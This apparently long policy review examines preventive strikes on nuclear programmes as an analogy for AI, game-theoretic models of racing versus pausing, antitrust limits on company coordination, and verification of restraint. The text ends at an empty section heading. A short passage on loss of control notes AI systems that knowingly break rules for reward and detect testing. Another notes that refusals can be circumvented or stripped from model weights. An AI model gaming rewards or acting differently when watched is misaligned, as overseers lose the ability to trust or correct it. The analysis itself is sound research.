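Governments were more likely to attack a nuclear programme if the two countries had already fought each other, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests differed widely. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor that of international condemnation seemed to deter them. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept substantial consequences if the threat seems serious enough.

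The estimated coefficient for earlier fighting is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. The coefficient is clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. Other researchers got the same figure using the original data and code, which rules out an arithmetical mistake but does not test the finding on new cases.

The result for retaliation needs more careful interpretation because the data set includes serious plans as well as actual attacks. A government that planned a raid but abandoned it for fear of war still appears in it. Fuhrmann later wrote that high military costs were part of the reason the United States did not bomb China or North Korea. Fear of retaliation may therefore do little to stop governments from considering an attack, but more to stop them from carrying it out. The study also includes no target that could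 have retaliated with its own nuclear weapons.

Two other studies look at conflict more broadly. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a weapons programme gives rivals a reason to settle their disputes by force before the programme is complete, and their comparison across countries supports this. Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising state starts out much weaker than its rival, and that shifts in which a rising state catches up with and overtakes a near-equal are less dangerous than many scholars have assumed. The American attacks on Iraq and Iran, both much weaker states, fit this pattern. Iran and Iraq were much more evenly matched when they bombed each other's nuclear sites in the 1980s, but they were already at war.

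### How far the comparison extends to AI

The willingness of Israel and the United States to attack weaker countries' nuclear programmes is weak evidence of whether China would attack American data centres. The United States and China are much closer in strength, and each could destroy the other's cities. There is little historical evidence about attacks on a nuclear power's programme. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed by a wide margin, but it did so during the Gulf War. In peacetime, nuclear powers have discussed and threatened attacks on each other's programmes but have not bombed them.

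The other conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps found made an attack more likely were a past violent conflict between the two states, diverging interests and a highly autocratic target. The United States and China fought in Korea and their interests diverge, but only China is highly autocratic. If these conditions applied to AI, an American attack on a Chinese project would therefore be more likely than the reverse. Most of the literature on AI, however, treats China as having the stronger motive to strike, because it is behind.

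Earlier attackers also had simpler targets. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility, and neither was close to having a bomb when Israel attacked. Early attacks are the easiest to carry out, but the evidence of a threat is also weakest then. American AI research is spread across many buildings and several companies. Its closest equivalent to a single vital reactor may be the few factories that make advanced chips, many of which are in Taiwan.

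Civilian use did not protect Osirak or the Iranian power station at Bushehr, which Iraq bombed in the 1980s. Data centres have far more civilian users than either, so an attack on one would have wider consequences, but an attacker could also find military uses in almost any large data centre to justify attacking it.

Mao and Saddam could order their nuclear programmes to start or stop, but an American president who wanted to end a crisis over AI would first have to restrain several private companies.

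Governments may also have much less time to decide whether to attack a rival's AI programme. Almost ten years passed between Mao's decision to build a bomb and China's first test, and US officials debated an attack for about three of them. Robert Johnson's analysis helped calm that debate, but his second study alone took roughly half a year. If recursive self-improvement changed the balance of power in that time, a government might have to act on its first impressions, when it was most afraid.

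An attack on AI would also have different effects. Iran seems to have kept its stockpile of enriched uranium through two bombing campaigns, even though enriched uranium is hard to make and impossible to copy. An AI model would be even harder to eliminate because a company can copy it in hours. Chips are more like the fragile centrifuges that enrich uranium. By the earlier estimate, destroying 90 per cent of the leader's research computing for a year would delay it by less than 11 months, compared with the four or five years that Robert Johnson expected from bombing China. Still, 11 months might be enough for a close rival to catch up.

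The attacks on Osirak and Iran suggest two further dangers. A government that had tolerated private AI research might respond to an attack by starting a secret military programme with far more money, as Iraq did. It would probably also end whatever openness it had allowed. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can drive a nuclear programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

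There are too few cases to estimate the probability of an attack. Many of the attacks were on Iraq and Iran, so the cases are not independent. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s and the Soviet Union did not attack China in 1969, but two peaceful outcomes are weak evidence that such confrontations are safe. If each had a 30 per cent chance of ending in an attack, there was still a 49 per cent chance that both would end peacefully.

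The record also omits some of the most relevant decisions. Some states may never have started a weapons programme because they feared an attack, and they would not appear in any list of targets. Governments keep their plans secret too. Historians first documented the Kennedy administration's discussions of an attack in 1988, 25 years later, and other governments may have come close to attacking without outsiders knowing.

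## Games of racing and pausing, between states and between companies

A state that fears a rival's AI can attack, wait, speed up its own programme, or offer to pause if its rival does the same. If a reckless winner could ruin both countries, it is doubtful that each side will race whatever the other does. Many writers assume that each will, because the winner gains so much.

### How a shared catastrophe changes the choice

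Suppose two states must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. A state does better by racing no matter what its rival does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore race and end up with 1, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

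If there is also a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −10 to both states whenever either races, racing alone is worth 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 10 = 2.75. The other payoffs change in the same way.

| A state's choice | No catastrophe possible | 15 per cent chance of −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, and the rival pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Race, and the rival pauses | 5 | 2.75 |
| Race, and the rival races | 1 | −0.65 |
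| Pause, and the rival races | 0 | −1.5 |

A state still does better by racing if its rival races, but it now does better by pausing if its rival pauses. This is a trust dilemma. Both states pausing and both states racing are stable outcomes, and two states that distrust each other can get stuck racing.

In this example, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 77 per cent likely to pause. If the catastrophe were worth −20, 33 per cent would be enough. The type of game also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance were 5 per cent and the loss 10, racing alone would be worth 4.25 and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

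In this game, a worse catastrophe never makes pausing alone attractive, because the state that pauses suffers the catastrophe too. When its rival races, racing is better than pausing by 0.85, however large the loss. The result changes if a second racer adds to the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent when one state races and 30 per cent when both do, racing together is worth −2.3, and a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does.

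### How likely a loss of control is

The catastrophe in most of these models is a loss of control, in which no state or company can direct or stop the AI it has built. Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen without the AI being hostile. Training rewards an AI for doing what its developers want, but the developers mostly don't know why it behaves as it does. Several goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour later. Some current systems knowingly break rules to earn a reward, and can often tell when someone is testing them.

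Racing makes the problem worse because safety work competes with capability work for time and staff. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for countries to share what they learn about safety.

Nobody can measure the risk that a state will cause a catastrophe by racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume it is 15 per cent. They base this on surveys in which the median researcher put the chance of human extinction at about 5 per cent, but 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of some disaster on that scale. In the opening example, the difference between 5 and 15 per cent determines whether the states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Expert opinion is therefore too divided to settle which game governments are playing.

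### Enmity, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and later work builds on this model. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

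A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams at full enmity (e = 1) and µ at 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving their enmity raises s to 1 and reduces the chance of disaster to zero. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

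| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |

Information increases the danger because a team that learns the race is close has more reason to cut corners on safety. When all capabilities are public, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a leader that is one point ahead takes no risk.

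This counts against Kreps's argument that a more transparent race would be safer. But the harmful information in this model is about how capable each team is. Information about whether a rival is keeping a promise to pause could still help, and the model does not test this because its teams cannot make such promises. The model also understates the reasons for caution because it never treats a disaster as worse than a bitter enemy's victory, while a government might well think human extinction worse than defeat.

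### When the prize outweighs the danger

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a simple condition for when two countries will race. In their model, each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets a benefit A, while the other gets a smaller benefit B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse of AI, war between great powers and loss of control.

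A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Accelerating gains a country 0.25 × 8 = 2, so it will accelerate whatever its rival does if the shared cost is below 2. If the cost is above 2, both countries would rather keep to the baseline, but each will still accelerate if it expects the other to, because a country that holds back bears the cost anyway, as in the opening example.

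Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Repetition can discourage a country from accelerating now, because its rival may respond by accelerating permanently. Suppose c is 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, a country earns 1 if both keep to the baseline, 0.5 if both accelerate, 1.5 if it accelerates alone and 0 if it holds back alone. The threat of retaliation then keeps both at the baseline only while the chance that AGI arrives in the next round is below 50 per cent. Once AGI seems close, there may be no later rounds in which to punish a cheat, so recursive self-improvement could undermine a pause when it mattered most.

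Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma under the same assumptions that people use to justify racing. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. An AI that could overpower a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. It could gain such an advantage only by improving very fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. The few people in charge of it would also have overwhelming power within their own country, so a race meant to defend liberal democracy could destroy it.

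Their illustrative payoffs, once arranged to fit their description, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for both racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state would need to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back to do the same. The result depends on their view that a lone winner would gain little. Someone who thought the United States could win, keep control of the AI and remain a democracy would give racing alone a much higher payoff.

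Katzke and Futerman also show why a state might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks its own project has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, but that China has a 20 per cent chance of building superintelligence if the United States holds back. If it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. But an agreement that reduced China's chance to below 10 per cent would make holding back safer, even for a government that cared only about its own survival.

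### Leaders that slow down and laggards that don't

These two-player games treat the countries as equals. Roussel and colleagues let one country be ahead. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and call the loss from uncontrolled superintelligence C. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing.

The model produces four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust either outcome is stable. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races. The following thresholds, calculated from the model's formulas, are for two evenly matched states.

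| Assumptions | Both race if C is | Trust dilemma if C is | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but the race is harder to predict | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both states behave alike, it has little need to take risks, and it pauses whatever the laggard does once C is above about 1.4. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader therefore pauses while the laggard races.

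One of the better arguments for racing is Aschenbrenner's. He wants the United States to build up a lead over China and use part of it to make superintelligence safe. A country six months ahead could pause for up to six months and still finish first. But the country behind might take more risks during the pause, and the leader might not know how much of its lead remained. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes China would not attack first and Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares that much.

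The Safe Harmony result also needs some caution, because a state that "pauses" in this model keeps working. Against an equally capable racing rival, it still wins 18 per cent of the time, and its AI is then always safe. That small chance of a safe win makes pausing worthwhile when C is very high. If the winner took everything and a state that paused could never win, no value of C would make it pause against a racing rival.

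Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These show concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against defeat, which is what C measures.

### When caution offers no protection

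Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches the bleakest result. He treats AGI as an investment that two states can deploy at a time of their choosing. The leader pays I to deploy it and wins a prize V with probability π. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

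Suppose π is 0.85, I is 1 and D is 50. A state would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than about 1.2, but it can expect to gain from deployment only if the prize is worth more than 10. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". With a prize of 5, leading is worth −4.25 and following −7.5, so a state deploys AGI even though it expects a loss. Doubling D widens the region without making either state more careful. A later version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), adds that competing states always deploy earlier than would be best for both together.

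Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides not to launch its missiles normally survives, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. With AGI, however, a state can decide not to deploy and still be destroyed by its rival's mistake.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the follower received 40 per cent of the prize, a state would prefer to lead only if the prize were worth more than about 5.9, up from 1.2. If the two shared it equally, neither would have a reason to lead. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs.

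### The payoff that decides the matter

The disagreement is mostly about whether racing alone is worth more to a state than both sides pausing. If it is, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is worth less, they face a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues leave this open, Roussel and colleagues calculate when the answer changes, and Katzke and Futerman argue that racing alone is worth far less.

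Tan reaches a different result because he compares leading only with following. In the example with a prize of 5, each state gets 0 if neither deploys, which both would prefer to −4.25. If both could choose to wait, they would face a trust dilemma. Tan's model is therefore good evidence that fear of catastrophe will not stop a state that is sure its rival will go ahead, but weaker evidence that two states could not agree to stop.

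The value of winning depends in turn on how badly the loser would fare. If AI gave the winner a decisive strategic advantage, B in the RAND model would be very low. If nuclear weapons still protected the loser, as Fearon expects, B might rise from 2 to 8. Accelerating would then gain a country only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so even a small shared risk would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A secure second strike therefore weakens the case for both racing and attacking.

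Sabotage makes restraint harder. In a model by Root, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. The competition intensifies when Root adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, or the option of a pre-emptive strike. Repeating the game does not make them cooperate, whereas in the RAND model the threat of retaliation can keep both countries at a steady pace. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse, the spread of AI to other actors and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

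### When fear of an unsafe AI becomes a reason to attack

Fear of losing control of the AI makes winning the race worth less, which favours a pause. But the same fear can also give rivals a reason to attack a project they think is unsafe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) include this fear in their case for MAIM.

Suppose a laggard would lose 50 if the leader dominated it, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a leader with superintelligence would do so. Its expected loss from waiting is 20. If an attack would certainly stop the project but lead to a loss of 25, the laggard waits. Now suppose the leader's project also has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which the laggard would lose 100. The expected loss from waiting rises to 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 20 = 32, so the laggard attacks.

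Promises of restraint do less to prevent such an attack. Even if the laggard completely trusted the leader not to dominate it, it would still expect to lose 15 by waiting. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent, it would attack despite that trust. The leader would therefore have to reassure the laggard about its engineering as well as its policy.

But an attack reduces the danger only if the attacker does not then create the same danger itself. If the laggard stopped the leader and then built an equally risky AI, its loss would be 25 + 15 = 40, which is worse than waiting. A state that attacks to reduce the danger must therefore either intend not to build such an AI itself or believe that it would be more careful than its rival. If its own project carried a 5 per cent risk, its loss from attacking would fall to 30, just below the loss from waiting.

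Governments and companies may easily believe that they are more careful than their rivals. Tan calls the resulting motive to go first a "saviour premium". If a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.85 and its rival's with probability 0.75, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 50, going first raises its expected payoff by 5. With this premium, the state in the earlier example would deploy AGI even if the prize were worth nothing. An accident that made the danger more obvious would give such a state a reason to hurry.

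A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence is less likely to start a war over it, but Rendall and colleagues point out that such a government may also neglect the danger of losing control of it.

Katzke and Futerman think a country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how close the country was to building it, or expected to win themselves. None of these conditions is reassuring. If rivals did not understand the stakes, there would be no need to race them, and if they expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. They also cite a war game about an AI race, in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict.

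### Companies in the same race

Companies face many of the same incentives. The first to build AGI might take most of the market, and each may fear that pausing would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues could equally be companies or countries.

But governments can enforce companies' promises. A leading company can commit part of its future gains to a competitor by selling it shares, and the competitor can sue if the leader refuses to pay. A rising state has no reliable way to do this. Companies can also merge, which countries hardly ever do. In the model, when teams have no information and are bitter enemies, merging five teams into two reduces the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent, and merging them all into one removes it. However, a single company would have enormous power, and its managers might still make a mistake that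 the model leaves out.

Violence is not a normal option for a company. Executives who bombed a competitor's data centre would go to prison, and a company can ask the police to protect its own data centres. A company that thinks a competitor is dangerously careless can appeal to regulators, the courts or the public.

Lawsuits are a limited remedy for catastrophe. Tan suggests making a developer liable for the damage its AGI causes and requiring it to put up money in advance. In a winner-takes-all race, the penalty must be as large as the catastrophe under his formulas, but a company cannot lose more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Enforcement also depends on the government remaining stronger than the company. If AI gave its owner a decisive advantage over foreign armies, the owner might also be able to ignore domestic courts.

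### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with suitable values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If competitors believed such a promise, it could remove much of the pressure to cut corners at the end of a race, because the leader would no longer fear that OpenAI would overtake it during safety tests. In terms of the 2013 model, OpenAI was promising to act as if its enmity towards a careful competitor were low.

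The promise left OpenAI to judge whether a competitor's values were suitable and how close that competitor was to success, which are the questions competitors are most likely to disagree about. It also did not restrain a careless leader, and OpenAI could keep racing against one.

According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, the promise and the rest of the charter survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. But Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI left the promise out of its new principles in April 2026. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody held the ring. Sharing would make winning the race less valuable, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to slow down for anyone.

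### Slowing down together

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They asked the American government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied publicly the same day.

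Six days later, paying AI subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that these public exchanges were part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Vanderpool, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence.

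Antitrust law normally protects customers from companies that agree to produce less or charge more. In a trust dilemma over a catastrophe, an agreement to produce less could protect everyone, including the customers. The law can affect which game the companies play. In the opening example, pausing together is worth 3 and racing alone 2.75. If each company expected to lose 0.5 in court over an agreement to pause, pausing together would be worth 2.5, and each would rather race even if the other paused.

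The suit could also discourage companies from announcing their intentions. Katzke and Futerman describe a public promise to cooperate as a weak kind of commitment, because breaking it damages a player's credibility. Executives will make fewer such promises if their lawyers expect the promises to appear in a complaint.

The plaintiffs have a serious point about who should decide. They want binding rules from governments that answer to the public, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026), which notes that no court has established their allegations. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. If the four companies agreed on a pace among themselves, they could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. A law would avoid that problem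 and would also bind companies that refused to join such an agreement.

Companies may be able to do some joint safety work without an antitrust waiver. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Sharing research on how to test a model is easier to defend than agreeing on when to release one. But the pressure to race comes from the pace of development, so an agreement that didn't change the pace would not remove that pressure.

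### A company's lead seen from abroad

Companies make no choices of their own in either the RAND model or the one by Roussel and colleagues. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. In the United States, competition between companies largely sets the pace, but a foreign government may see their work as an extension of American state power, as Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind's.

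Americans make the same inference about China. When campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a ban would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues recount that it cited as evidence a plan for superintelligence announced by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba and backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The plan was much weaker evidence of the Chinese government's ambitions than of Alibaba's.

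Frelinger and Mueller warn that public claims about dominance can add to the alarm. Katzke and Futerman cite, as an example, Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Rendall and colleagues find that much of the lobbying promoting the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in lighter regulation. They think China might start racing to superintelligence if it came to believe that the United States was already doing so.

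A national pause is also harder to trust when it depends on several companies. Suppose each of four American companies has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a voluntary pause. If they decide independently, the chance that all four keep to it is about 66 per cent. In the opening example, a state needed to be 77 per cent confident before it would pause, so China could have good reason to trust each company and still decide to race.

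## Promises, verification and agreements that could remove the motive

If the United States expected AI to give it overwhelming power, it could promise never to use that power to destroy or subjugate China. In the basic model of preventive war, such a promise fails because nobody could enforce it once power had shifted. Patell and Guest ask whether an American government could still make the promise credible. They call this strategy restraint, meaning a decision not to threaten a rival's existence even if AI made that easy.

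The promise is narrow, because the United States could keep it and still outgrow China or displace it abroad. It would do little to reassure a Chinese government that feared decline more than conquest. Some Americans might also object to reassuring an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be protecting itself, since a war with a near-equal would do it great harm even if it won. At times in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

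### Why good conduct today proves little

The power-shift problem is that today's evidence and incentives may mean little once a country is far more powerful. A $1 trillion penalty is about 3 per cent of America's annual economic output. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the same penalty would be 0.3 per cent.

The type-shift problem is that a government's aims can change, whereas standard models of signalling assume that each state has a fixed "type", meaning the aims and preferences that its rivals cannot observe. A president who sincerely promised restraint may lose the next election, or may become more ambitious once the country can achieve more. If each new president has an independent 80 per cent chance of being restrained, the chance that three in a row will be restrained is 51 per cent.

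### Signals an aggressive leader would also send

Diplomatic assurances are what game theorists call cheap talk, because an aggressive government can give them as easily as a peaceful one. A costly signal is supposed to be more convincing. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, which differ in when the sender bears the loss.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would disgrace the government if it broke it |
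| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Expensive research on making AI obey limits |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Staff to maintain those limits every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the payment back if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds |

Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10. Subjugating China would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 10 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and gain the 50 later. China therefore learns nothing from sunk costs or instalment costs, since an aggressive government would pay any amount that a restrained one would.

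Tying hands, by contrast, means attaching a penalty to breaking the promise. If that penalty were greater than 50, even an aggressive government would keep the promise, so China could rely on it without knowing which kind of government it faced.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their country gained from it. A state that dominated the world would also have little to fear from other governments. Patell and Guest think the loss of reputation would still help deter a state from breaking its promise, though it probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

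Congress could make a first strike politically harder by requiring the president to consult it beforehand. The wording would matter, because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill, which never passed, would not have covered such an attack because it applied only to operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Presidents can also keep most of Congress uninformed about covert operations.

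Some reassurances could cause alarm. The Defense Department could relax the secrecy rules for its most sensitive weapons programmes to show how it would control AI-designed weapons, but a rival might conclude that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because a rule change is only weak evidence of a decisive weapon.

### AI that cannot help with conquest

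A leader could instead try to make the abuse impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might build AI that lacks the dangerous abilities, or AI that has them but refuses to use them to violate another country's sovereignty. For example, they could write respect for sovereignty into the model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it.

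Training of this kind is unreliable, and users often find ways around a model's refusals. Anyone who has the model's weights can also remove the refusals cheaply. The United States would therefore have to prove that its models respected sovereignty when inspectors tested them, and that nobody had altered them since.

An AI that refused every military request could still change the balance of power. If it invented better underwater sensors for studying the oceans, a navy could use them to hunt submarines. A guarantee strict enough to rule this out would also block much useful science.

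Recursive self-improvement makes the problem harder, because each AI system would have to pass the restriction on to its successor. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the restriction would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. But if a system reliably preserved its rules, its developers might be unable to correct a bad one.

### Escrow, active shields and automatic penalties

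Patell and Guest describe three further mechanisms as speculative, and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable that the leader loses if it breaks its promise. The leader could wait until it got the assets back and then attack. Keeping American AI chips abroad indefinitely would avoid that problem, although a more powerful United States might seize the chips or no longer need them. If the host country could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack on China, the United States would have to strike the host and China at once. Patell and Guest also suggest adding things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but the threat of losing them seems unlikely to deter a government willing to conquer China.

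Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987, are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. An interceptor might fire only after detecting an attack, or a missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. But the interceptor's operator could feed it false evidence of an attack, and an enemy could hide a real attack so that the interceptor stayed locked. A geographical limit is easier to build because the weapon only has to determine its location. Rivals would also need proof that the leading power was not building unrestricted weapons elsewhere.

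Between nuclear powers, even a purely defensive weapon can be threatening. If the United States had interceptors that reliably stopped Chinese missiles, it could attack with its existing nuclear missiles and expect little retaliation. Active shields would therefore reassure China only if they also limited American missiles, or were too weak to protect the United States from Chinese retaliation.

Automatic degradation would punish the leader without anyone having to decide to. For instance, a switch might cut the power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. An enemy that could fake the evidence could disable those data centres just before attacking. The sensors could also raise a false alarm by mistake. If the chance of that is 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 years is about 26 per cent. The leader could also train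 new AI systems that the switch did not control.

### When the laggard is unsure

These mechanisms look weak partly because they have to reassure a rival that is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to abuse that advantage. A real Chinese government would probably have doubts about both, and Patell and Guest argue that each doubt means the United States has to provide less reassurance.

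Suppose, as before, that China would lose 20 by attacking and 50 by being subjugated. If an attack were certain to prevent subjugation, China would attack when it put the chance of subjugation without one above 40 per cent.

| China's estimate of the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage | China holds back if it puts the chance of abuse below |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 40 per cent |
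| 49 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 36 per cent | Any level |

In the middle row, China sees a 70 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get it. Even a modest signal of restraint might then be enough to remove its motive to strike first, and in the last row no signal is needed.

The effect is weaker if China fears subjugation more. If China put the harm of subjugation at 200, it would attack whenever the chance of subjugation was above 10 per cent. With the 49 per cent estimate, American promises would have to bring the chance of abuse below about 20 per cent. Doubts about American power may also disappear as AI improves, so reassurance that was enough one year could fall short the next. But if China expected to catch up eventually, American promises would have to hold only until then.

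### Agreements to slow down, and what inspectors could check

The leader could agree to limit how fast it gains power instead of promising to use that power well. Rivals would then need to verify what it was doing now rather than predict what it would do once nobody could resist it. An agreement to share AI could have a similar effect if it let rivals keep up, but not if the leader could withdraw access at any time.

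Verification can make mutual restraint possible in a trust dilemma. In the earlier example of racing and pausing, a state needed to be 77 per cent confident that its rival would pause. Suppose it starts at 60 per cent, and inspectors catch half of all cheating and raise no false alarms. A clean report raises its confidence to 75 per cent, which is slightly too low. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheating, a clean report raises its confidence to 88 per cent.

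Rivals would have to verify that known AI systems met the agreed limits and that no powerful systems were hidden. Patell and Guest consider both difficult. Hardware gives the best evidence about hidden systems. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so a register could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre, where inspectors could check its serial number. Chips that left the factory before the register began would be harder to trace.

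Electricity use provides a separate check. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from satellites and grid records. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only 1.5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use. If better software eventually let 1,000 chips do what 100,000 do today, a project would become much easier to hide.

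A limit on chips wouldn't by itself stop recursive self-improvement, because AI can keep improving its own software on the chips it already has. Inspectors would also have to see what the chips were doing. Chips might keep tamper-resistant records of their work, which inspectors could compare with what a company had declared. Patell and Guest discuss chips that could enforce limits directly, but the technology might take several years to develop.

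Detailed inspections can expose secrets to a rival, but limited ones leave room for cheating. Chinese engineers might learn how to build better models from records of training runs, and Chinese planners might use floor plans to choose targets. The leader has more secrets to lose, while the laggard may worry more about revealing targets. One possible compromise is a device, examined by both sides, that reports only whether a data centre is within the limits. Each government would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with it.

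### The "dead zone" and an AI cartel

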